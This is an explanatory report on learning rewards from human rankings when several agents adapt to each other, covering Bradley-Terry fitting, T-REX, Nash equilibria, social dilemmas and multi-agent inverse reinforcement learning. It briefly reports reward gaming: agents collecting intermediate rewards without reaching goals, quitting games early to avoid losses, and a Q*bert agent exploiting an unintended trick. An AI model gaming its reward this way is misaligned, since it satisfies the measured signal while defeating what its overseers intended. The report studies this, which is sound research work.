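# Learning rewards from human preferences when several agents adapt to each other

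## Background: rewards learned from rankings, and games between learning agents

Reinforcement learning from human preferences trains a software agent when nobody can write its goal as a formula. People compare recordings of the agent's behaviour, a program fits a numerical reward to their choices, and the agent trains on that reward. Much of the early work dealt with one agent at a time. When several agents share an environment, the reward an agent gets for an action depends on what the others do, and the others may also be changing. People's comparisons alone therefore don't determine whether the agents end up cooperating or competing.

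### Rewards and comparisons

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that picks the actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy so that the total reward over a run becomes as large as possible on average. (Many versions give later rewards less weight; the formulas below leave that out.)

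Someone has to supply the reward, and this is often the hard part. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the examples of a household robot and a car in busy traffic. Success is hard to define in either case, and a formula that looks reasonable can have loopholes. They mention agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. An alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward an agent pursues from its behaviour. But this requires someone who can do the task well, and people can't easily demonstrate how to steer a robot with many joints and an inhuman body, though they may still recognise good movement when they see it.

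*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents on a reward learned from people's comparisons of short clips. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better clip, called a tie or declined to compare. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. While the agent practised on the current version of the learned reward, a neural network kept refitting that reward to all the answers so far. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The paper also reports experiments in which a program replaced the contractors and preferred whichever clip had more of the task's true reward. In this report, a ranker is any person, rule or model that decides which of two recorded behaviours is better, so the contractors and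 the program are both rankers. Most of the multi-agent studies use a program of this kind.

To get from choices to numbers, one needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which works like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Take two trajectories A and B (a trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and of the actions of all agents) with total rewards R(A) and R(B). Then:

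P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

If the totals are 4 and 2, the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. Equal totals give 0.5. To fit the reward, a program adjusts it until these probabilities agree as well as possible with the recorded choices. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is a sum over all comparisons:

loss = − Σ log P(chosen trajectory preferred to the other)

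If the totals are 4 for A and 2 for B, a ranker's choice adds about 0.13 to the loss if it is A and about 2.13 if it is B. After a choice of B, the next adjustment brings the two totals closer together.

The formula depends only on the difference between the totals, so totals of 104 and 102 also give 0.88. Comparisons therefore identify how much better one trajectory is than another but not the overall level of reward, which is why Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero. Even the size of the difference depends on the assumption about errors. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that, with unlimited comparisons, we can infer the size from how often the ranker errs, provided the errors follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the ranker never errs, we can infer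 only the order. Real people may not err as the formula assumes, and Christiano and colleagues included a 10% chance of a random answer because people make mistakes even on obvious pairs.

This matters more when there are several agents. If each agent's reward is learned from a different person's rankings, a reward of 3 for one agent isn't comparable to a reward of 3 for another, because the level of each reward is arbitrary and its scale reflects how consistent that person's rankings were. Anyone who adds the rewards to get a group reward is therefore making a choice that isn't determined by the data.

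### T-REX: learning from ranked demonstrations

The contractors had to keep answering while the agent trained. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) instead collected all the rankings before the agent trained. Its algorithm, T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), takes a small set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss to fit a neural network that assigns a reward to each state, so that a higher-ranked demonstration gets a higher total. Twelve demonstrations make only 66 pairs, so the team cut them into shorter pieces, gave each piece the rank of its demonstration, and trained on thousands of pairs of pieces. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then optimises a policy on the finished reward, without further human input.

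An agent trained on ranked demonstrations can end up better than its demonstrator. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so a mediocre demonstrator produces a mediocre agent. T-REX looks for a reward that explains why one demonstration ranks above another. If the better runs get further along a track, the network can learn a reward that increases with distance, even past the furthest point any demonstrator reached. Rankings also help exclude a reward of zero everywhere, which is useless because it makes every behaviour optimal. It fits a ranking badly because it predicts that both demonstrations in every pair are equally likely to rank higher.

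On eight Atari games, with twelve demonstrations per game from a partly trained agent, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven. In Breakout it averaged 221 points, while the best demonstration scored 32. The exception was Hero, where it scored 0 and the best demonstration scored 13,235. These experiments ranked the demonstrations by the games' true scores. In another test, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared the same demonstrations. Their judgments agreed with the true scores on between 59% and 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. A successor called D-REX needs no human rankings. As *SPLASH!* (2025) describes it, D-REX adds noise to the demonstrator's policy and ranks noisier runs lower.

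A high score doesn't show that the learned reward captured what the demonstrator wanted. In Q\*bert the agent averaged 32,346 points against a best demonstration of 800, although the learned reward tracked the true score poorly. The agent had learned to lure an enemy off the edge of the board repeatedly, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. Ranking methods also face theoretical objections. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) constructed data sets on which a ranking method of this type keeps a fixed error, while the error bound for their own method can be made arbitrarily small. They add that ranking provides no information when two demonstrators are equally good at different tasks.

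*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) describes a weakness in both T-REX and D-REX that is probably their most worrying one when there are several agents. Both fix the reward before training, and the agent may later reach states that the demonstrations never covered. A lone agent reaches such states by changing its own behaviour, but in a group, a change in one agent's behaviour can lead all the agents to them.

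### Games with several agents

The standard model of several agents in one environment is the Markov game. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) defines a Markov game as having a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of each next state from the current state and everyone's actions, and one reward function per agent. Each agent tries to maximise its own total reward. With a single agent, this is ordinary reinforcement learning.

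For a plain example, take a red and a blue delivery robot in a warehouse with an aisle wide enough for one. The state is where both of them are. When they meet at the aisle, each either drives in or waits. Suppose their total rewards come out like this, with the red robot's first:

| | Blue drives | Blue waits |
|---|---|---|
| Red drives | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Red waits | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

A unilateral deviation occurs when one agent changes its policy while all others keep theirs. For example, both robots have been driving in, and red starts to wait while blue keeps driving. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by a unilateral deviation. "Red drives, blue waits" is a Nash equilibrium because red's reward would drop from 3 to 1 if it waited, and blue's would drop from 2 to 0 if it drove. "Red waits, blue drives" is also a Nash equilibrium, and the definition gives no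 basis for choosing between the two.

The Nash gap measures how far a set of policies is from equilibrium. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the sum over agents of what each could gain by changing only its own policy. If both robots drive, either could raise its payoff from 0 to 2 by waiting, so the gap is 4. Other papers, including *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026), use the largest single gain, which here would be 2. Both versions are zero exactly when the policies are at equilibrium, but their values aren't directly comparable.

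The Nash gap detects a failure that single-agent measures miss. Bergerault and colleagues show that learned policies can match the experts' states and actions, at the same frequencies, and still have a large Nash gap. Experts at an equilibrium never enter some states, so their recordings contain no information about how to behave there. If blue always waits and red always drives straight through, no recording shows what blue does when red stops halfway. An agent that deviates can steer the game into such a state and gain from the other agent's behavior there.

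Agents can have a small Nash gap without cooperating. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all lose if all do so. For example, when two crews fish the same lake, each does better by taking a bigger catch, whatever the other does. But if both take the bigger catch, the stock collapses and both are worse off than if they had held back. The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player version with a single move each. Mutual selfishness is an equilibrium in that game, so its Nash gap is zero. Sequential social dilemmas spread the same conflict over many steps. The lake and the aisle are both mixed-motive games, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

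The Bradley-Terry model needs little change to handle several agents. Zhang and colleagues give each agent its own comparison signal, using the formula above with that agent's total reward in place of R. An agent label is a judgement made about one agent or on its behalf, and a team label is a single judgement about the joint behaviour of all the agents. In both cases the trajectory contains every agent's actions, so a ranker who marks down a run in which red sat idle may be reacting to red's policy or to blue's habit of blocking the aisle.

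### What "adapting" can mean

Studies of agents that adapt to each other differ a good deal in who does the adapting, and when.

Sometimes only the experts adapt, and they finish before the recording begins. Yu and colleagues model such experts as taking turns choosing a good but not always perfect response to what the others are doing, until the overall pattern of behavior stops changing. The learner gets a fixed set of recordings and can't ask for more. In the warehouse example, blue learned to wait for red before the recordings began, so every recording shows it waiting.

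Experts may also still be learning while they are being recorded. The order of the recordings is then informative, because later ones correct mistakes made in earlier ones. Brown and colleagues tested this with one agent by ranking its runs in the order it produced them, assuming that later runs were better. On most of their simulated robot tasks, the results were comparable to those from true scores. The assumption is less reliable with two learners, because blue may do worse than before when it faces an improved red.

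Trained agents may also keep learning after they meet. Suppose two robots learned in separate buildings, from different people's rankings, and now share a warehouse while still learning. Each is part of the other's environment, so both environments keep changing. The same is true of agents that train together from the start. Christiano and colleagues had a mild form of this problem with a single agent. Their learned reward kept changing during training, so they chose learning algorithms that cope with such changes. With several agents, the other agents' policies change as well. In this setting, one could watch cooperation or competition develop, whereas recordings of settled experts can at most show whether a learner reproduces cooperation that was already there.

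### What would count as emergence

A behaviour counts as emergent only if nobody ranked for it or wrote it into the reward formula. If the rankers put runs with polite robots at the top and the robots become polite, the training has worked, but the politeness isn't emergent. Turn-taking would be emergent if the rankers compared only the number of parcels delivered and the robots started taking turns at the aisle. Competition can emerge in the same way. Robots rewarded for their own deliveries might start blocking each other, though no one rewarded blocking.

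Such a claim also needs comparisons. One can train each robot alone and see whether it still pauses at the aisle, perhaps because it brakes before every corner. One can also train the same pair on different rewards and see whether the turn-taking disappears. If it appears under every reward, the layout of the warehouse is the likelier explanation. The measure should be something other than the learned reward, such as how often each robot gives way, because the agents were trained to optimise that reward.

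A learned reward makes the first of these conditions harder to check. Anyone can read a formula and see whether it includes turn-taking, but a neural network may have learned to treat turn-taking as a mark of the high-ranked runs even if no ranker considered it. In Pong, for instance, T-REX learned a reward that favoured long games without a clear winner, which was not what the ranking was based on. Checking the recordings helps, because if the best-ranked runs already contain the behaviour, the agents may simply have learned to reproduce it. The Q\*bert trick was in none of the recordings, and restraint between agents would be much more convincing if it, too, were absent from every recording and appeared only once the agents trained together.

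## A two-player game in which the ranking decides the outcome

The prisoner's dilemma is small enough to trace a ranking from the ranker's judgement to the agents' behaviour. The worked example in this section is an illustrative calculation made for this report, and it involved no human rankings or trained agents.

Two agents each make one move, cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's move. These are the payoffs, with the agent's own first:

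| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs could be parcels delivered or fish caught. The agents train on rewards fitted to a ranker's comparisons of recorded games, rather than directly on these payoffs.

### Four rankers, four games

Suppose the ranker prefers outcomes with a higher total payoff. Mutual cooperation totals 6, each unequal outcome 5 and mutual defection 2. If the ranker errs as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, mutual cooperation beats mutual defection in 98% of comparisons, and an unequal outcome beats it in 95%. Fitting the model to these frequencies gives rewards 4 and 3 higher than that of mutual defection. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the fit recovers the frequencies correctly whenever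 some set of scores could have produced them. The overall level of the rewards is arbitrary, so we can set mutual defection at 2, which gives learned rewards of 6, 5, 5 and 2.

Three other rankers might care about the agent's own payoff, about its lead over the partner, or about the sum minus the gap between the two payoffs. The same procedure gives:

| Outcome | Own payoff | Sum | Own minus partner's | Sum minus gap |
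|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Agent cooperates, partner defects | 0 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Agent defects, partner cooperates | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A move is dominant if it earns more whatever the partner does. With the own-payoff reward, defection is dominant, since it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. With the sum, cooperation is dominant (6 instead of 5, and 5 instead of 2). With own minus partner's payoff, defection is dominant again (5 instead of 0, and 0 instead of −5). With the sum minus the gap, neither move is dominant. An agent with this reward, called inequality-averse below, does best by matching its partner's move, which earns 6 instead of 0 against a cooperator and 2 instead of 0 against a defector. Two such agents therefore have two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

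Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, call a system cooperative if the agents share one reward and competitive if their rewards sum to zero. When both agents have the same type of ranker, own-payoff rankers leave the game mixed-motive and own-minus-partner's rankers make it competitive. Rankers that use the sum of the payoffs or the gap between them make it cooperative, because the sum and the gap are the same for both agents, so one team label would serve for both. Two inequality-averse agents can still get stuck at mutual defection, because sharing a reward removes the conflict of interest but each agent still has to expect the other to cooperate.

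Some rankers fall between pure self-interest and the sum of both payoffs. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) analyses players who add a fraction of the partner's payoff to their own. Its formula implies that in this game defection is dominant when that fraction is below 1/4 and cooperation is dominant when it is above 2/3. At one half, the agent defects against a cooperator (for a weighted payoff of 5 rather than 4.5) and cooperates with a defector (2.5 rather than 1.5). Two such agents have equilibria in which one exploits the other, as in the game of Chicken, so a somewhat more generous ranker can replace mutual defection with one-sided exploitation.

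### Pairing agents with different rankers

Now let each agent have its own ranker and learn its best reply to the partner it meets. The original payoffs are then as follows, with the row agent's first:

| | Own payoff | Sum | Own minus partner's | Sum minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own payoff** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Sum** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |
| **Own minus partner's** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
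| **Sum minus gap** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 or 1, 1 |

The sum-trained agent gets 0 against an own-payoff agent, which gets 5. The sum-trained agent has no reason to change, because its learned reward is 5 for this outcome and would be only 2 if it defected. The inequality-averse agent cooperates with a sum-trained partner and defects against an own-payoff one, so it avoids the payoff of 0.

The own-payoff row and the own-minus-partner's row are identical, so an observer couldn't tell from play in this game whether an agent wants a high payoff or a lead over its partner, although a ranker who cares only about the lead is indifferent between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Adding another move would distinguish the two goals. For example, if agents could give up 1 point to take 3 away from their partner, only an agent that wants a lead would do so.

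The sum-trained agent did poorly, but Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) found in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* that giving one agent concern for its partner's reward can raise that agent's own payoff in the long run. In a stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, a lone stag hunter does badly, and foraging is safe. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of agents on hand-written payoffs, with both agents learning. Making one agent weigh both rewards equally led the pair to hunt together almost as often as making both do so. The results differ because a selfish agent's best reply to a stag hunter is to hunt too, while its best reply to a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect. Even without the temptation to defect, one prosocial agent may not be enough. In a five-player game where the least effort determines everyone's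 result, making several agents prosocial sometimes didn't help.

### The order of the outcomes is not enough

Two inequality-averse agents can end up with 3 each or 1 each. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 6p on average and defecting earns 2(1 − p), so cooperating is better if p is above 1/4.

Now suppose that only the rankers' rate of agreement changes. The data compare mutual cooperation with each of the other outcomes. The rankers prefer it to an unequal outcome 99.8% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 6. They should prefer it to mutual defection 98% of the time but do so only 73% of the time, perhaps because two symmetrical runs look alike in a short recording. A frequency of 73% corresponds to a gap of 1, so the learned value of mutual defection becomes 5 instead of 2. The order of the outcomes hasn't changed, but cooperating now gives the higher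 expected reward only if 6p exceeds 5(1 − p), which requires p above 5/11, or about 45%.

A partner who cooperates 35% of the time falls between the two thresholds. With the accurate reward, cooperating earns 2.1 and defecting 1.3, so the agent cooperates. With the distorted reward, cooperating still earns 2.1 but defecting earns 3.25, so it defects.

The error also matters when both agents are learning. Suppose each starts with a random probability of cooperating, between 0 and 1, and repeatedly adjusts it in small steps to increase its expected reward. They reach mutual cooperation if their two starting probabilities add up to more than twice the threshold. That happens in 87.5% of cases with the accurate reward and about 59% with the distorted one.

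Only uneven errors do this. If the rankers were less consistent on every pair, so that all the gaps halved, the rewards would be 3, 0, 0 and 1 and the threshold would still be 25%. More comparisons don't necessarily correct an uneven error. Suppose the rankers also compare mutual defection with the unequal outcomes and choose it 88% of the time, as they should. The data now imply gaps of 1, 2 and 6, which no set of rewards can match because 1 and 2 don't add up to 6. Pukdee and colleagues show that the fitted rewards then give the closest possible match to the observed probabilities, with more weight on pairs that occur more often in the data. With equally many comparisons of each kind, the rewards are about 3.45 for mutual cooperation, 2.3 for mutual defection and 0 for an unequal outcome. The threshold is then 40%, so the agent still defects against the partner, who cooperates 35% of the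 time.

Experiments with learning agents show the same sensitivity, though with written payoffs and no ranker. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) trained two agents on a stag hunt that paid each agent 4 if both hunted the stag, 3 for hunting a hare while the other hunted the stag, and 1 if both hunted hares. Only the payoff for hunting the stag alone varied, from −5 down to −100, so the order of the outcomes never changed. The agents rarely learned to hunt the stag together, and they did so less often as the penalty grew. A theorem in the paper shows that agents that start at random and follow the reward gradient have at most about a 27% chance of learning to hunt the stag together when the penalty is −5, and 2% when it is −100.

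Real rankers may make uneven errors. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that how often people choose one option over another is a poor guide to how much the difference matters to them. People will almost always prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley-Terry model treats both improvements as equally large. Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay for the better of two language-model answers, on more than 25,000 pairs. The amounts didn't follow the distribution that Bradley-Terry implies, and a model trained on them predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. That comparison favours the model trained on amounts, since it was tested on the same kind of data, and the payments were hypothetical. As in the spelling example, rankers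 in the game may notice an unequal outcome at once and overlook a loss that both agents share, even if the shared loss matters more to them.

### Inequity aversion

The inequality-averse ranker resembles a standard model of how people judge payoffs. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people dislike being behind others and, usually less strongly, dislike being ahead. For two players with payoffs x (own) and y (the other's), the utility is:

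U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

Here α measures aversion to being behind, which later authors call envy, and β measures aversion to being ahead, which they call guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at most α and lies between 0 and 1. Part of their evidence comes from a 1989 study by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, who had people rank outcomes that differed in what they and another person received, then estimated a utility function from the rankings. Participants ranked outcomes that left them behind well below equal ones, and many also disliked being ahead, though less strongly.

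In the example game, an agent with this utility gets 5 − 5β from exploiting a cooperator and 3 from cooperating, so it cooperates with a known cooperator if β is above 0.4. It always defects against a known defector. As Fehr and Schmidt point out for the prisoner's dilemma in general, mutual cooperation therefore requires both players to be averse enough to inequality, and if either player is selfish, mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

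Envy makes cooperation harder here because it makes being exploited feel worse. Hashidate derives the gain from cooperating for any belief about the partner. With β at 0.6 and no envy, cooperating in this game pays off if the partner cooperates more than half the time. If α is also 0.6, the partner must cooperate more than 80% of the time. The sum minus the gap corresponds to no envy and a β of 1 (with every value doubled), so its threshold is only 25%. Fehr and Schmidt exclude a β of 1 because such a person would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead by a dollar. The ranker in the example therefore favours cooperation more than the people their model describes.

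The effect of envy can reverse when agents can punish each other. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave groups of five learning agents a version of this utility in two video games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the field to clean the water supply. In Harvest, a patch that the agents pick bare never grows back. Agents in both games could fine each other. Guilt raised the group's total reward in Cleanup, but envy didn't. In Harvest, envy helped much more than guilt, even when only one of the five agents had it, because envious agents fined those who picked too much. All five agents learned at the same time, but the researchers wrote the reward themselves instead of learning it from rankings. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) also reports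 that agents cooperate better in sequential social dilemmas when their objective combines altruism with fairness, much as the sum minus the gap does.

An agent normally has to know how well the others are doing to use such a reward. Hughes and colleagues let every agent see a running total of everyone's rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) proposes a way for agents to cooperate without observing each other's rewards, which would suit robots trained by different people.

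### Repetition, uncertainty and mixed rankers

Selfish agents can cooperate if they meet repeatedly and remember what happened. Suppose both agents have the own-payoff reward, and after each round there is a 50% chance of another. Each cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. Continued cooperation earns 3 per round over an average of two rounds, or 6. Defecting at once earns 5, then 1 in each later round, which also averages 6. If the chance of another round is any higher, cooperating earns more. A ranker who compares only each agent's own total payoff could therefore get two cooperating agents without ranking for cooperation.

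But learning agents are not guaranteed to find this arrangement. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, note that always defecting remains an equilibrium of the repeated game and can attract learners more strongly than reciprocity does. They therefore built reciprocity into their agent, which learns one policy from the sum of both rewards and another from its own reward alone. It starts with the first and switches to the second for a while when its partner has gained too much by deviating. This protects it from the exploitation that the agent trained only on the sum suffers in the pairing table. In longer games, cooperation is a sequence of choices rather than a single labelled move, so the agent has to estimate how much its partner has gained.

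The pairing table also assumes that each agent knows what its partner will do. When agents don't know this, the outcome can depend heavily on what they expect, as Hashidate shows. In one of his examples, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −2. Every player puts some weight between 1/3 and 1 on the partner's payoff, and each knows only its own weight. If all expect cooperation, a weight of 1/3 is enough to make a player cooperate, so everyone does. If all expect defection, cooperating requires a weight of 1, so practically everyone defects. Both expectations prove correct, though the players' preferences are the same in the two cases.

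Finally, a single reward may be fitted to answers from people who disagree. Suppose half the answers come from own-payoff rankers and half from sum rankers, with equally many comparisons of every pair of outcomes. The fitted reward puts exploiting the partner slightly above mutual cooperation, and being exploited above mutual defection. Two agents with this reward are playing Chicken, which neither group of rankers would have produced alone. The reward also orders the outcomes as a single ranker would who gives the partner's payoff half weight. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result of this kind by Qin and colleagues: a finite set of pairwise choices can't identify the different preferences among the people who made them. Identifying those preferences requires rankings of three or more options at a time.

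## Inferring rewards from experts who respond to each other

Recordings of skilled behaviour can replace rankings. With one expert, inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that makes the recorded behaviour nearly optimal. This test fails when there are several experts, because an action may be good only given what the others do. In the warehouse example, the red robot drives into the narrow aisle because the blue one waits. A program that observes only red, and treats blue as part of the building, will infer that driving in is always rewarded. If red then meets a robot that also drives in, both get a reward of 0.

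One could instead look for rewards under which the experts' joint behaviour is a Nash equilibrium. But as Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, a constant game always meets this condition. Each agent's reward is the same for every outcome, so no agent can gain by changing its policy. Methods for several agents need a further assumption to exclude this solution, and they differ a good deal in which one they use.

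None of these methods uses a ranker. Most experts in the experiments are programs that either follow a hand-written policy or were trained on a known reward. They finished adapting to each other before the recording began.

### MA-GAIL and MA-AIRL

Early methods for several agents mostly assumed a particular kind of game, such as one with a fully shared reward. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018) introduced MA-GAIL for general Markov games. Each agent has a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a state and action came from the expert's recordings or from the agent. The agent's policy earns reward for actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Policies and discriminators train in alternation until the discriminators do no better than chance. Researchers who know that the agents share a goal can use one discriminator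 for the whole group, and another version handles two opponents with opposite rewards.

Song and colleagues tested MA-GAIL in simple simulated worlds. In one task, a speaker who can't move has to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. With a shared discriminator, 200 recorded episodes were enough to match the experts. Behaviour cloning, which only learns to predict the expert's action in each state, did not match them even with 400. In another task, two-legged walkers carry a long plank together. The experts had walked on flat ground with heavy weights, and the learners had to cope with bumps and lighter weights. After ten demonstrations, cloned walkers failed 39.8% of the time and MA-GAIL's walkers 26.2%. A shared discriminator assumes that the agents have a common goal, which can hurt performance when they compete. In a task called keep-away, one agent tries to reach a landmark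 and an adversary tries to stop it. Against a cloned adversary, the agent scored 28.7 if it trained with its own discriminator and 26.6 with a shared one.

The theory behind MA-GAIL calls for replacing one expert with a learner while the other experts stay, which would show how experts respond to an unfamiliar partner. Recordings can't show this, and Song and colleagues had no access to the experts during training, so they matched the behaviour of a group of learners to that of a group of experts. MA-GAIL also yields no usable reward. When training succeeds, every discriminator gives a probability of 0.5 for everything, so the reward is the same everywhere, as in the constant game.

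Yu and colleagues designed MA-AIRL to recover rewards as well as policies. They assume that the experts are at what they call a logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. In a game with a single move, the agents take turns revising their actions, and the agent whose turn it is picks action a with probability

P(a) = exp(λ · r(a, others' actions)) / Σ exp(λ · r(a′, others' actions))

where the sum runs over all its possible actions a′. If λ is 0, it picks at random, and as λ grows, it comes closer to always picking the best reply. After many turns, the probability of each combination of actions settles down, and these probabilities are the equilibrium. For longer games, the same rule applies at each step, working backwards from the last one, with expected future reward (plus a bonus for randomness) in place of r.

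In the warehouse with λ = 1, if blue is waiting, red gets 3 for driving and 1 for waiting, so it drives with probability 0.88. If blue is driving, red gets 2 for waiting and 0 for driving, so it waits with probability 0.88. Blue responds to red with the same probabilities. In the long run, exactly one robot drives in 88% of cases, and each robot is the one driving in half of these. A constant game no longer fits this behaviour, because agents with nothing to gain would choose at random. But the model gives both conventions equal weight. Two real robots would probably settle on one, and their recordings would then contain no examples of the other.

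MA-AIRL gives the discriminator a special form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + q)

Here q is the probability that the agent's current policy gives to the action, and f is a function that the program learns. Training repeats four steps:

1. The current policies play the game while the program records them.
2. The program draws pairs of states and actions from these recordings and from the experts'.
3. For each agent, it adjusts f to bring D closer to 1 on the expert's pairs and closer to 0 on the agent's own.
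4. Each agent's policy takes a step of reinforcement learning with log D − log(1 − D) as its reward, which works out as f − log q.

When the copy is perfect, D is 0.5 here too, but this now means that exp(f) equals q, so f still contains information. If red has learned to drive with probability 0.88 when blue has stopped, f is log 0.88, or −0.13, for driving and log 0.12, or −2.13, for waiting. The difference is 2, the same as between red's true rewards of 3 and 1. In longer games f also reflects how promising the next state is, so MA-AIRL splits f into an estimate of the immediate reward and a term that depends only on the states before and after the action.

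Yu and colleagues trained experts on known rewards and recorded 200 episodes of 50 steps each. In a task where three agents must cover three landmarks, the experts averaged −43.2, MA-AIRL −47.5, MA-GAIL −52.8 and random agents −391.3. In keep-away, an expert agent averaged −7.37 against MA-AIRL's copy of the adversary and −6.80 against the original, so the copy was a slightly tougher opponent. The rewards MA-AIRL learned in keep-away had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true rewards, compared with 0.45 for MA-GAIL. In the cooperative tasks, the agents' separately learned rewards were highly correlated with each other, although the algorithm had no information that the agents shared a goal.

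MA-AIRL can infer from behaviour alone that agents are on the same side, at least when the experts are nearly optimal and the goals are simple. Both teams tested the copies in groups of copies or against fixed opponents. Neither trained a new opponent to exploit them, which turned out to be an important limitation.

### What behaviour reveals about rewards

A high correlation in a few tasks doesn't mean that the experts' behaviour determines their rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the observed policies form a Nash equilibrium. Their running example is a stag hunt in which two players always hunt the stag. The only condition on each player's payoffs is that, when the partner hunts the stag, joining in pays at least as much as hunting a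 hare. The payoffs when the partner hunts a hare can be anything. All of the following games are therefore feasible (the payoffs are the same for both players):

| | Both hunt stag | Stag alone | Hare while partner hunts stag | Both hunt hare | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True game | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Both stag; both hare |
| Alternative 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Both stag |
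| Alternative 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −10 | Both stag; one stag and one hare |

In the first alternative, hunting the stag is dominant, which removes the risk that makes the game interesting. In the second, a player can hunt hares at the partner's expense. Single-agent inference is also ambiguous, but all optimal policies for a single agent earn the same under the true reward. In a game, different equilibria can have very different payoffs, and a wrong reward can lead agents to an equilibrium that the real game doesn't have. Freihaut and Ramponi consider requiring a feasible reward to preserve every equilibrium of the original game. This would require knowing all of them, and computing even one is intractable in general.

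Assuming that the experts' choices are partly random makes it possible to infer more about their rewards. Under entropy regularisation, each agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable. Its best policy then follows a logistic rule like the one in MA-AIRL, except that each agent responds to the others' action probabilities. Small differences in how often an agent picks two actions therefore reveal how much more it gains from one than from the other.

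In their example, the first player's choices are half as sensitive to payoffs as the second's. At equilibrium the first player hunts the stag 78% of the time and the second 89%. Let x be the advantage of stag over hare when the partner hunts the stag, and y the advantage of hare over stag when the partner hunts a hare. If both players have the same payoffs, the logistic rule gives two equations:

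0.5 · (0.89x − 0.11y) = log(0.78 / 0.22)

0.78x − 0.22y = log(0.89 / 0.11)

The solution is x ≈ 3 and y ≈ 1, which matches the true game and rules out both alternatives in the table. Freihaut and Ramponi rely on the randomness to leave only one equilibrium, but the randomness has to be strong enough. If both players were ten times as sensitive as the first player is here, the game would again have two equilibria, one where they nearly always hunt the stag and another where they nearly always hunt hares.

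Even if we know the probabilities exactly, we learn only the differences x and y. If the players' payoffs may differ, each player gives us one equation with two unknowns, so we learn only how much the player gains from an action, averaged over its partner's actions.

This is a serious limitation for anyone interested in cooperation, because an agent's choices depend only on how its own action changes its reward, not on how its partner's action does. If we add 10 to an agent's reward whenever its partner defects in the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, defecting still earns 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector, so agents in a single round behave as before. But mutual defection now pays each of them 11, against 3 for mutual cooperation, so there is no longer a dilemma. We can't tell the two games apart from recordings of play, but we can if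 a ranker compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection.

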